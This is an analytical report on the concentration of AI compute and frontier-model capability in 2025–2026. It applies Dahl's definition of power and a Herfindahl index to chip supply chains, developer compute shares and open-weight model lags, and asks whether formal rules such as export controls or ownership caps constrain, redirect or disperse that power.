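# Whether formal rules can constrain concentrated AI compute and capability, or only move the power elsewhere

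## What it means to constrain power, move it or leave it untouched

On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce sent a private letter to the AI developer Anthropic. Within hours, Anthropic was switching off its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer. Both were back in service by 1 July.

Anthropic complied with the directive for nearly three weeks, though it said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it disagreed. When the restriction ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. By then, it was an open legal question whether export controls can govern access to an AI model at all, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export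 restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. One observer could call the episode a limit on a powerful company, another could call it the transfer of a decision from the company to the government, and a third could say it left the company's power untouched because the same models went back on sale.

A few companies and two countries, the United States and China, hold most of the computing power used for advanced AI and most of the strongest models. Legislatures, regulators and courts have begun responding with safety statutes, export controls and competition cases. Nearly every law on advanced AI leaves room for disagreement about whether it weakens those who hold this power, divides the power among them or passes it to someone else. The question is partly factual, but answering it requires first defining power and what would count as a change in it.

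### Compute, training and frontier models

Compute refers both to the specialised chips that train and run AI models and to the operations those chips perform. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) counts it as one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms, all of which depend on skilled people. The typical chip is a graphics processing unit, or GPU. GPUs were originally designed to draw images, and AI researchers took them up around 2010 to 2012.

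Most current AI models are neural networks, which are very large sets of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. During training, chips repeatedly pass huge quantities of text or other data through the network, measure how far its output is from the target (the next word of a sentence, for instance), and adjust the numbers to reduce the error. Running the finished model, called inference, is simpler because the chips only apply the now fixed numbers to a request to produce an answer. A single training run takes far more compute than a single answer, but Sastry and colleagues estimate that popular models give so many answers that inference already took up most AI compute in 2024. A shortage of chips can therefore stop a developer from building a model or from offering one to the public.

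A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far. That standard keeps rising, and meeting it has become expensive. The compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years and was doubling about every six months in early 2024, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues of a longer paper.

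Control of compute gives power over other people because chips are physical. Someone can copy an algorithm or a dataset without taking it from its owner, but a chip sits in one building, and whoever owns the building can keep others from using it. Sastry and colleagues call this property excludability. They add that outsiders can detect large clusters of chips, that anyone can count and measure chips, and that very few firms make them. A developer without its own data centres has to rent, usually from one of the hyperscalers, the few companies (including Amazon, Google and Microsoft) that own the largest data centres, and there are models it cannot build if they refuse.

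The developer of a frontier model has the same kind of control over its customers. They use the model over the internet, on machines that the developer owns or rents, so the developer can cut them off in an evening, as Anthropic did. A developer gives up that option if it makes the model open-weight, which means publishing its parameters, because anyone with suitable hardware can then keep a copy and run it.

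Compute alone does not determine what AI systems can do. Heim and colleagues point out that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than human experts, needed fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what OpenAI's GPT-4 took. The researchers who developed the Transformer, the design underlying today's language models, had roughly the same amounts of compute and data as their predecessors. Several of the nineteen people who wrote the longer paper worked at OpenAI, a large buyer of compute, and the summary describes suspicion about this as healthy.

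### Power as a difference in what others do

Most later discussion of power starts from the definition in *The Concept of Power* (1957), by the political scientist Robert Dahl: A has power over B to the degree that A gets B to do what B would not otherwise do. Dahl imagines standing on a street corner and commanding all drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but he has no power over them because they were driving on the right anyway. A police officer does have power over drivers if he sends them left or right at a junction where most would otherwise go straight on.

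The difference can be written as a subtraction. Let w be something A does and x the response A is after. The amount of A's power over B, which Dahl labels M, is

M = P(B does x, given that A does w) − P(B does x, given that A does not do w).

In Dahl's example, a student called Jones has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If his professor threatens to fail him if he doesn't read it, the chance rises to 99%, so M, the difference, is 0.98. When M is zero, there is no power. M can also be negative, as with a father whose request that his son stay home and mow the lawn reliably makes the son go swimming instead.

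The formula is useful for judging laws. A statute that requires AI companies to publish a safety plan, when they all already publish one, will have perfect compliance and an M of zero. The order of events also matters. Dahl asks who runs a company whose senior officials immediately obey each new policy its president announces, then supposes that the president got each policy from the head of sales. A legislature that enacts a text drafted by the firms it regulates is in the president's position, so the firms' later obedience is weak evidence of who has power over whom.

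Dahl also separates the base of power from its use. The base is all the resources an actor could exploit, and it is inert until the actor exploits them through some means, such as a threat, a promise or a refusal. Ten thousand chips in a warehouse are a base. They become power when their owner tells a start-up that it may rent them only if it drops a competing product, and the start-up complies. There is also no single scale for ranking all actors. Dahl compares his own ability to bring ten students to a Friday examination with the New Haven police's ability to stop about half the motorists near his office from overstaying the parking limit, and concludes that any ranking of the two would be arbitrary. Ranking a chip owner against a ministry is similarly arbitrary unless we specify whom each has power over, and in what matter.

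This approach has a gap if one applies it only to open disputes, as Dahl's colleagues tended to do when they studied contested decisions and recorded who won. Steven Lukes, in *Power* (1974), calls that the one-dimensional view and sets beside it the criticism of the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, who held that power has a second face, the ability to keep a question from coming up for decision. They called the result a nondecision. A demand for change may be stifled before anyone voices it or before it reaches the body that could act on it, and if it gets through, opponents can still cripple it while officials put it into effect. A researcher who counts AI statutes passed and fines collected will miss the licensing scheme that no legislator proposed for fear that a large employer might build its data centres elsewhere.

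Lukes adds that people can also exercise power by shaping what others want, so that no conflict arises. Evidence for this kind of power is thin. Nelson Polsby, one of the scholars Lukes criticises, had objected that if an analyst may credit people with "real" interests they never express, no observation could prove the analyst wrong. This is a serious problem for claims about hidden desires, but much less of one for claims about control of the agenda, which tends to leave a paper trail of withdrawn bills, clauses deleted between drafts and agencies that never receive a budget.

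### Formal power and actual power

A formal rule is a statute, regulation, court order or official directive that a public body can enforce. Formal, or de jure, power is the power that such rules assign to an actor. Actual, or de facto, power comes from money, capability, organisation or force, regardless of the rules. *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) uses this distinction to model how an elite that loses formal power may invest in actual power.

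Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* similarly distinguishes the right to decide from effective control over decisions within firms and other organisations. In their theory, effective control depends on who has the information. If a director signs whatever the chief engineer recommends because only the engineer understands the machine, the engineer has effective control even though the director still has the right to decide.

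An AI regulator may have the legal right to forbid a model and still depend on the developer, or on a competitor, to learn what the model can do. The order of June 2026, for example, followed a report by researchers at Amazon, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). But a government can also turn formal power into actual power by using its legal right to tax to raise money for chips and engineers.

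### Four effects and how to tell them apart

A formal rule aimed at a powerful actor may have no effect. It may constrain the actor, so that it can no longer do, or no longer does, something it otherwise would. It may redirect power, moving it to another holder or use without reducing it. Or it may disperse power among more holders who can check one another. Three observations help distinguish these results: whether the actor's conduct changed, who gained the power to decide, and how many independent holders of power there are afterwards.

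| Effect | Did conduct change? | Who gained the decision? | Independent holders afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No, compared with what would have happened without the rule | Nobody; the old holder keeps it | As before |
| Constraint | Yes; the actor gives up or loses an option | Nobody; the option is gone | As before, or fewer |
| Redirection | Yes, though someone can still do what the actor used to do | A new holder, or the old one for a new purpose | About as before |
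| Dispersion | Yes; the actor has to reckon with others | Several holders, each over a part | More than before |

Each observation can mislead. Conduct has to be compared with what would have happened without the rule, which nobody can observe. A firm that scraps old chips the month after a cap takes effect may have been about to scrap them anyway. The person who gained a decision is the one whose refusal can now stop the project, who may not be the person named in the law. Counting holders means counting independent decision-makers, so five companies with one owner count as one holder, and for some purposes so do five companies that depend on one lender.

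The answer can also change over time. On 20 June 2026 the Commerce Department's order was clearly a constraint. Ten days later the restriction was gone, but Lutnick's letter to the company, as Ghaffary and Eastland describe it, recorded a promise to cooperate with officials on "protocols and standards" for future models. The more interesting question by then was who would decide on the next release.

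### An invented case: the 20% cap

Suppose a country has 100,000 AI chips. Firm A owns 60,000, runs its own models on 20,000 and rents the other 40,000 to start-ups. Four smaller firms own 10,000 each. Training a frontier model takes 15,000 chips, so a start-up that wants to train one can only ask Firm A, which turns away potential rivals. Parliament then passes a law barring any firm from owning more than 20% of the country's chips, so Firm A has to give up 40,000.

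Suppose a registry office enforces the cap by checking only the names on ownership certificates. Firm A sets up two companies, sells 20,000 chips to each and keeps control of both through its shareholders. The register now shows seven firms, none above the limit, but the same people still turn start-ups away, so the law has had no effect on Firm A's power over them.

The rule constrains power if a competent auditor traces ownership and the buyers all live abroad and take the chips away in small lots. Every exported chip also lowers the national total, so Firm A has to sell more than it first seems. Once it has exported 40,000 chips, it holds 20,000 of the country's remaining 60,000, which is still above the 20% limit of 12,000. It must keep selling until it holds 10,000 out of 50,000. No firm in the country can then train a frontier model alone or rent out enough chips for one. Firm A can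 no longer pick its rivals, and nobody else in the country has gained that power, but the start-ups are no better off.

The ministry of technology might instead both enforce the cap and buy the surplus. The 20% limit applies only to firms, so the ministry puts all 40,000 chips in a state data centre. Firm A still has the 20,000 it needs for its own models but has none left to rent out. Start-ups now apply to the ministry, where an official may turn them down for reasons of industrial policy, security or personal advantage. The cap has redirected the power to refuse them all from one firm to one office. Heim and colleagues warn more generally that central control over compute invites abuse by regulators and governments as well as by companies.

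The cap disperses power only if the surplus goes to buyers who are independent of Firm A and of each other. If an honest auditor enforces the cap and each of the four smaller firms buys 10,000 chips, the country will have five firms with 20,000 chips each. Each can train a frontier model or rent out enough compute for someone else to do it, and a start-up refused by one firm can ask the other four. But if Firm A lent the smaller firms the purchase price on condition that they never rent to its competitors, the register would show the same holdings and the start-ups would be no better off than before.

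There are two general arguments about how such cases will turn out. The first, the overshadowing argument, is that dominant actors have enough actual power to defeat, rewrite or outlast formal rules. On this view, Firm A will get the lax registry or the convenient loan, however the cap is worded, because it can outspend any opponent.

The premise of the redirection argument is that only an equally strong power can bind a strong one. On this view, whoever takes 40,000 chips from Firm A must be at least as strong as Firm A, so regulation only changes who is strong.

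## How compute, data and capability become concentrated

In the hypothetical case of the 20% cap, one firm already owned most of the chips. In the real industry, concentration begins earlier, in the supply chain. One firm makes the machines that print the finest circuits, one firm runs most of the factories that use them, and three firms make the memory that AI chips need. Most of the finished chips then go to data centres owned by five companies, whose tenants use the chips to earn the money that pays for the next order. Data is harder for a few firms to control than chips are.

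### From the lithography machine to the data centre

Chipmakers print circuits with lithography machines, which project patterns of light onto silicon wafers coated with light-sensitive material. The smallest features require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the world's only manufacturer of EUV machines, according to its *Strategic report* (2026). ASML shipped 48 of them in 2025 and has about 83% of the whole lithography market, including older types of machine, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. A standard EUV machine costs roughly $180 million. Mint's *AI's Biggest Boom Set To Face Major Reality Check* reported that the newest type costs around $400 million and takes more than a year to deliver.

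Money alone would not let a newcomer compete with ASML. Carl Zeiss SMT is ASML's sole supplier of lenses and mirrors, under an exclusive arrangement, and ASML admits that it would effectively go out of business if Zeiss ended the relationship. Engineers with the right skills are scarce and rarely come from other industries. ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025, and its latest generation of machines took almost ten years to develop. Chipmakers can make 7-nanometre chips without EUV, but it is expensive, because older machines need up to 34 patterning steps where EUV needs nine. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC has made a 7-nanometre phone chip for Huawei this way, though Tom's Hardware notes doubts about whether enough of the chips work for large-scale production.

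Most firms that design AI chips pay a contract manufacturer, or foundry, to make them. Taiwan's TSMC took 75% of the revenue of pure-play foundries, which mainly manufacture for others, in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research (2026). Samsung took 6% and SMIC 5%. The research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share at 72.5% in the previous quarter, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expects a 44% share for the year, using a wider definition of the industry that includes companies making chips they design themselves. These figures cover more than AI chips, and TSMC's share of AI chips alone is probably higher. A market analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) said that every leading AI chip still goes through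 TSMC's factories.

The barrier is partly money and partly the skill of producing working chips in volume. TSMC planned to invest between $60 billion and $64 billion in 2026, according to The Business Times' *TSMC posts 6th straight quarter of record profit* (2026). TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had devices from the newest, 2-nanometre generation on the market in early 2026, before TSMC. Samsung's foundry share still fell, and Counterpoint Research says that raising its proportion of usable chips remains key to winning advanced orders. TSMC also mounts processors and memory in a single package, and demand for that service has exceeded supply too.

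High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, consists of stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly enough to keep it busy. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of this market, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). A year earlier SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%, so the ranking can shift quickly while the suppliers stay the same. China's CXMT grew from 4% to 10% of the market for ordinary working memory over that year but does not appear in the HBM figures. Stacking is difficult because one faulty layer can spoil the whole stack. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) reports that large buyers of memory increasingly sign long-term supply agreements, so a newcomer may also find the best customers taken.

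Nvidia, which designs chips but does not manufacture them, accounts for more than 60% of the computing power of all AI chips, according to *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026). The figure comes from the research institute Epoch AI, which measures computing power in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 chip at 8-bit arithmetic, so a million chips that are 2.3 times as fast as the H100 count as 2.3 million. The unit ignores differences in memory and software.

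Software is a large part of Nvidia's advantage. Programmers write for its chips through CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and a team that changes chips has to rework its code and habits. Nvidia was still the default in 2026 in counts of the chips cited in AI research papers, according to Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026). Yet some of the largest users have left or never depended on it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google's own chips, called TPUs, make up almost 4 million of the roughly 5 million H100-equivalents it owns. Amazon's Trainium chips plausibly supplied over half of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Moving away from CUDA seems manageable for a company spending billions, but much harder for a laboratory with ten programmers.

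Data centres are the easiest stage to enter. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install new hardware, and later that year it needed only weeks. xAI, now part of SpaceX and renamed SpaceXAI, had about 550,000 H100-equivalents running at two sites in Memphis by the end of 2025. The obstacles are finance and electricity. Worldwide capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026 and absorbing most of the hyperscalers' operating profits, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Electricity grids can also fail to keep up. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes how Ireland's energy regulator adopted a new policy on connecting data centres because demand was growing so fast.

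American companies dominate the end of this chain, but the stages with the fewest suppliers are in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. These suppliers also depend on their customers. Two customers accounted for 38% of ASML's sales in 2025, so refusing to supply either would hurt ASML badly too. Being the only seller is a large base of power in Dahl's sense, but how much of it a seller can use depends on how many other buyers it has and whether its government will let it sell to them.

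### Owning compute and using it

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024, according to Epoch AI. The institute had published no later figure by the end of November 2026. Google alone owned about a quarter of the total. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips and any capacity they rent abroad. Epoch AI thinks smuggling may be significant but is unlikely to involve the millions of chips needed to close much of the gap.

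These estimates define ownership loosely. Epoch AI attributes some data centres to a technology company even when outside investors own part of them or lenders hold them as security. More importantly, the owner of a chip is often not its user. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they depend on. Google and Meta own enormous numbers of chips, but they use many of them to rank posts, choose advertisements or serve cloud customers rather than for their AI laboratories.

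Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore counts compute by who uses it for AI research, training and inference. The table gives its estimates for December 2025, with the range Epoch considers 90% likely to contain the true figure. The last two columns are calculated from the middle estimates.

| Developer | Compute used, H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of the five | Share of 16 million |
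|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% | 10.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% | 9.9% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% | 7.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% | 6.2% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% | 3.8% |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap too much to say with confidence which was ahead. OpenAI's figure has the firmest basis, because the company disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted that into a number of chips using Nvidia's sales mix, then checked the result against OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services, which gave a similar figure of 1.64 million. Anthropic's figure rests mainly on a memo its competitor OpenAI wrote for investors. For Google and Meta, the difficulty is working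 out how much of the parent company's compute goes to the laboratory. The list omits Chinese developers, although Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) says the leading ones belong in principle among the developers Epoch AI wants to track.

Whether the owner or the user has more power depends on the contract between them. A cloud company that has leased out a data centre for five years cannot lawfully evict the tenant in the second year. Its power lies in choosing the tenant, setting the terms and deciding whether to renew. Those terms can be expensive. When a cloud company sells access to Anthropic's models, Anthropic reportedly gives it about half of the gross margin, which came to $360 million in 2025. A large tenant also has some leverage, because a cloud company that lost it would have a great deal of capacity to fill. Nvidia told investors that one AI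 company had contributed a "meaningful amount" of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers, and Epoch AI thinks this was very likely OpenAI.

A company can also gain the use of compute without owning it. In 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. SpaceX also develops frontier models, so Anthropic now depends on a competitor for part of its compute, and SpaceX has given up chips it could have used to compete with Anthropic.

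### One index and two denominators

Economists often summarise concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A market with one firm scores 100², or 10,000. Squaring the market shares gives large firms extra weight, so a market split evenly between two firms scores 5,000, while one split evenly among a hundred firms scores 100.

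If the five developers in the table are the whole population, the index is about 2,220. The lowest possible score for five firms is 2,000, when each has exactly 20%, so these five divide their combined 6.1 million H100-equivalents fairly evenly. About four and a half firms of equal size would produce the same score. The index does not measure the five developers' share of the world's compute, and it would be the same if they used all of it or a thousandth of it.

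To measure that, we need each developer's share of the world total, which is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If a chip takes three months to go from sale to operation, about 16 million were running then, and if it takes six months, about 12 million. The five developers' squared shares add up to about 580 if the total is 12 million, 325 if it is 16 million, 290 if it is 17 million and 210 if it is 20 million. A worldwide index would also include the users of the remaining compute, who would add little if they are numerous and small.

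Counting the Colossus 1 lease as a transfer of 300,000 H100-equivalents from SpaceXAI to Anthropic, with everything else as it was in December 2025, would raise the index among the five from about 2,220 to 2,360. Their contribution to an index based on the world total of 16 million would rise from 325 to about 345. An index based on ownership would not change.

A court or competition authority would not accept either denominator as a market. In competition law, a market usually consists of the products that customers would switch between if the price of one rose, within the area where they can buy them. The world total includes chips that no start-up can rent, such as those that rank Instagram posts. The group of five mixes companies that rent compute to others with companies that only use it, and it leaves out Amazon and Microsoft, where a start-up would probably look first.

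### From compute to revenue and back to compute

A developer with more compute can train a better model, a better model attracts customers, and their payments buy more compute. Marciniak calls this a cumulative advantage but does not measure it. If the loop works as described, developers that are already ahead should increase their compute faster than everyone else.

OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Because newer chips do more work with the same electricity, its computing power roughly quadrupled each year, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Epoch AI gives what it calls a naive illustration of how such a difference could concentrate compute. If the two leading developers started with 20% of the world's compute and quadrupled theirs every year while the total tripled, their share would grow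 by a third annually. It would double in about two and a half years and pass 80% within five. Two years of data are too few to establish a trend.

The link between revenue and compute became clear in 2026. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter, and its quarterly spending on compute reportedly rose from about $3 billion in that quarter to $6 billion in the next. In 2025, however, Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute and took in only $4.5 billion in revenue, according to reports that Epoch AI cites. Investors had to cover the difference, along with all the company's other costs. A young developer can therefore buy compute well before it has the revenue to pay for it, as long as investors expect that revenue to come. If they lost confidence, the loop between revenue and compute could break even if the models kept improving.

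More compute does not reliably produce a better model. Google DeepMind probably used more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, yet in May 2026 Epoch AI judged it to be behind OpenAI and Anthropic in agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software over many steps with little supervision. Meta's laboratory had around a million H100-equivalents and was still spending heavily to catch up. New customers bring in money for later chips, but serving them takes up some of the present ones. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half of its compute to serve users and the other half for research and training.

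Capability can also lead to more capability without going through the market, because developers increasingly use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse results for the next model. A developer can use a new model internally before selling it, and during that time competitors cannot buy the same help. Compute then does some of the researchers' work as well as powering their experiments. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much this speeds up progress, because the developer decides what to count as the model's contribution. The supply of chips also limits the gain. A laboratory that doubles its supply of ideas may not progress any faster if every promising idea has to wait for a test run.

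Companies that raise money early also get a better place in the queue for hardware. In October 2026, ASML said customers were already looking to place orders for 2029 and 2030, The Business Times reported. A competitor that raises the same sum two years later may find that others have already taken the factories, memory and electricity. The loop cannot keep increasing the leaders' share indefinitely, though. Once they use most of the world's compute, their compute can grow only about as fast as the total. Epoch AI estimates that quadrupling it every year would then require capital spending to more than double annually, from about $1 trillion in 2027. Competitors may also copy methods or find cheaper ones, which affects how long any lead lasts.

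### Suppliers that finance their customers

Some of the money in the loop comes from the companies that sell the chips. In a Los Angeles Times opinion piece (2026), the law professor Nikolas Guggenberger writes that Nvidia has invested $30 billion in OpenAI, has guaranteed $105 billion for the development of OpenAI's data centres, and plans to invest $10 billion in Anthropic after Anthropic goes public. He does not explain when Nvidia would have to pay under the guarantee, and its risk depends heavily on those terms.

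In a hypothetical investment of this kind, a chip maker buys $10 billion of shares in a developer. The developer spends the money renting compute from a cloud company, which spends $6 billion of it on the chip maker's products. The chip maker now has $6 billion in sales and still owns the shares. It gains from both if the developer prospers, but if the developer fails, the shares lose their value and the orders that made the chip maker's sales look healthy disappear at the same time.

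When a supplier gives a guarantee, it promises to pay a lender or landlord if the developer cannot. The supplier pays nothing at first, but the developer can borrow more, or more cheaply, than its own finances would allow. The developer then fills the extra data centres with chips, quite possibly the supplier's. Lenders and landlords charge a new developer without such a backer for its full risk, so the supplier's choice of whom to back helps decide who can compete at the frontier.

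Guggenberger argues that these ties make the whole industry vulnerable to the failures of a few people, and he wants competition authorities to investigate the ties. A reasonable reply is that the same money can reduce concentration. Unlike Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have no search or advertising business to pay for their compute, and without outside finance they might have had to sell themselves to a company that has one. As with the purchase loans in the invented case, the effect depends on the conditions attached to the money. A developer that takes Nvidia's money is still an independent buyer if it remains free to rent Google's or Amazon's chips, but much less so if it has promised to use only Nvidia's.

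Some investments by suppliers are not circular in this sense. ASML put €1.3 billion into the French developer Mistral AI in 2025 and holds about 11% of it. Mistral doesn't buy lithography machines, so the money does not return directly to ASML as orders. ASML gains some influence over Mistral and help using AI in its own products.

### Data as a separate advantage

Data, unlike chips, is easy to copy, so it gives a developer a lasting advantage only if others cannot get it, either because the holder keeps it secret or because copyright or a contract blocks access. There is much less evidence on how much this advantage matters than there is on compute. Marciniak includes data among the assets that concentrate power and says that firms gather usage data to improve later products, but his article is a narrative review and does not estimate the improvement.

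User feedback is the form of data most closely tied to the revenue loop. When someone rejects an answer, rewrites a paragraph or keeps a piece of generated code, the developer learns something about what worked, if its terms allow it to use the record. OpenAI has around one billion users, according to Epoch AI, while a new competitor has none. The value of feedback probably does not grow in proportion to its volume. A developer learns almost nothing from the millionth complaint about the same mistake, but a record of an engineer spending six hours on an unusual fault may be useful and hard to obtain elsewhere. The developer whose customers do difficult work is therefore likely to gain the most from feedback, even if another developer has more customers.

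Google and Meta have the largest stores of platform data, including searches, videos, posts and records of what people do with them. Yet in the spring of 2026 Epoch AI described one as behind in agentic coding and the other as trying to catch up. This suggests that a large platform is not enough to produce the best models, but the evidence is weak, because each company differs from its competitors in many other ways, and the law or its own promises may keep it from training on private material. The same data is valuable for choosing advertisements, and advertising income pays for chips.

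Under an exclusive licence, a developer pays a publisher or archive for data that it agrees not to license to anyone else. How much the developer gains depends on whether competitors can find similar data elsewhere. If one newspaper sells exclusive access to its articles, competitors can learn much the same facts and style from other newspapers. The only complete record of how a certain type of turbine fails has no substitute, but it mostly improves a model's answers about turbines. Exclusive licences are therefore more likely to create strong positions in particular industries than a general lead in capability.

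Open-weight models suggest how far a developer can get without any of these assets. Epoch AI describes models like those of China's DeepSeek as not too far behind the leaders in quality, although Chinese companies own only about a twentieth of the world's AI compute and have no access to American platforms' private records. These companies may have learned partly from the leaders' published methods or their models' answers, so the comparison does not prove that private data is worthless. It suggests that developers without such data can still compete, but with somewhat worse models.

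Synthetic data, which a model generates for training, could weaken the advantage of those who hold human data. It works most clearly where a computer can check the result. A model can write a thousand attempts at a programming problem, run each against a set of tests and keep the ones that pass as examples for its successor. Essays and legal advice have no equivalent test, so errors are more likely to enter the training material, and human judgement keeps more of its value there. A laboratory that cannot afford a newspaper's archive may be able to use synthetic data instead, but it still needs chips to generate and check that data.

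## How long a lead in compute and capability lasts

Competitors would be gaining on the leading developers even without any new law, because chips are getting cheaper, newer training methods need less compute, some developers publish their models, and others train theirs on the output of the leaders' models. But the leaders also benefit from much of this, and they spend more every year. Whether compute and capability stay concentrated therefore depends on how fast both the leaders and their competitors advance.

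### What lets others catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, assume that a dollar buys 1.4 times as many chip operations each year as it did the year before. Better algorithms add to this by reducing the number of operations needed for the same result. The paper uses a factor of 2.8 a year for that gain, taken from Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Ho and colleagues' data are compatible with a halving time anywhere from five to fourteen months, or a yearly factor anywhere from 5.3 to 1.8. Hernandez and Brown's earlier *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found a halving time of sixteen months for image recognition, a yearly factor of about 1.7.

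If better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a model by a factor of 2.8 each year, then algorithms and hardware together make a training budget go 3.9 times as far each year. A model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $1.7 million in three years. Small developers may gain less, because many algorithmic improvements save more on large training runs than on small ones, as *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) points out.

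An open-weight release lets others use a model without paying to train it, but the supply of such models depends on whether a fairly small number of companies are willing to publish them. Alibaba, which has released many open-weight models, offers its larger Qwen 4 only through its own service, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Companies do this with their own models to make small, cheap versions. A competitor that does it avoids some of the research and failed experiments behind the stronger model, though it still needs chips for its own training. Tom's Hardware reports that many observers believe Chinese developers owe much of their progress to distillation, but several leading Chinese developers deny it.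 Developers of stronger models can make distillation harder by blocking suspicious customers or hiding the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Outsiders cannot distil a model that its developer keeps for internal use.

### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones between 1 January and 28 May 2026. The estimate uses its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score. For each day, Epoch AI took the highest-scoring open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This test is lenient, and the lag grows to six months if the open-weight model must have the higher estimated score. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

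The true gap between open-weight and closed models may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at the public ones. Closed developers also sometimes hold back their best models, so the comparison leaves those out.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked only at cyber tasks. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI estimates that these models trail the best closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. On these, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on computer networks.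 In one, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model from November 2025. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has few such networks and they lack active defenders. It also warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities.

A lag of a few months can mean a wide gap in performance. In the summer of 2026, Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, completed a 32-step attack once in ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a joint British and American evaluation. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on one benchmark, against 56 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model from April, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's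 GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026). Those results come from Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's broader index of cyber skills.

The lag also depends on when it is measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to calculate that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had come out since. In June, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) had extended a trend line on another of the firm's indices and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December. Dborin doubted this result because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five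 months throughout. A journalist at Tom's Hardware now expects the lag of Chinese models to grow to as much as nine months, as the United States restricts the renting of chips and the leading developers guard against distillation.

### Whether a small budget can catch up

The developers in these comparisons are rich by most standards. Gundlach and colleagues ask whether even a developer with a fixed budget of $1,000, whose model they call "meek", could approach the frontier. At the price they assume, $1,000 buys about 10²⁰ operations, whereas Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 10²⁵ to train V4-Pro.

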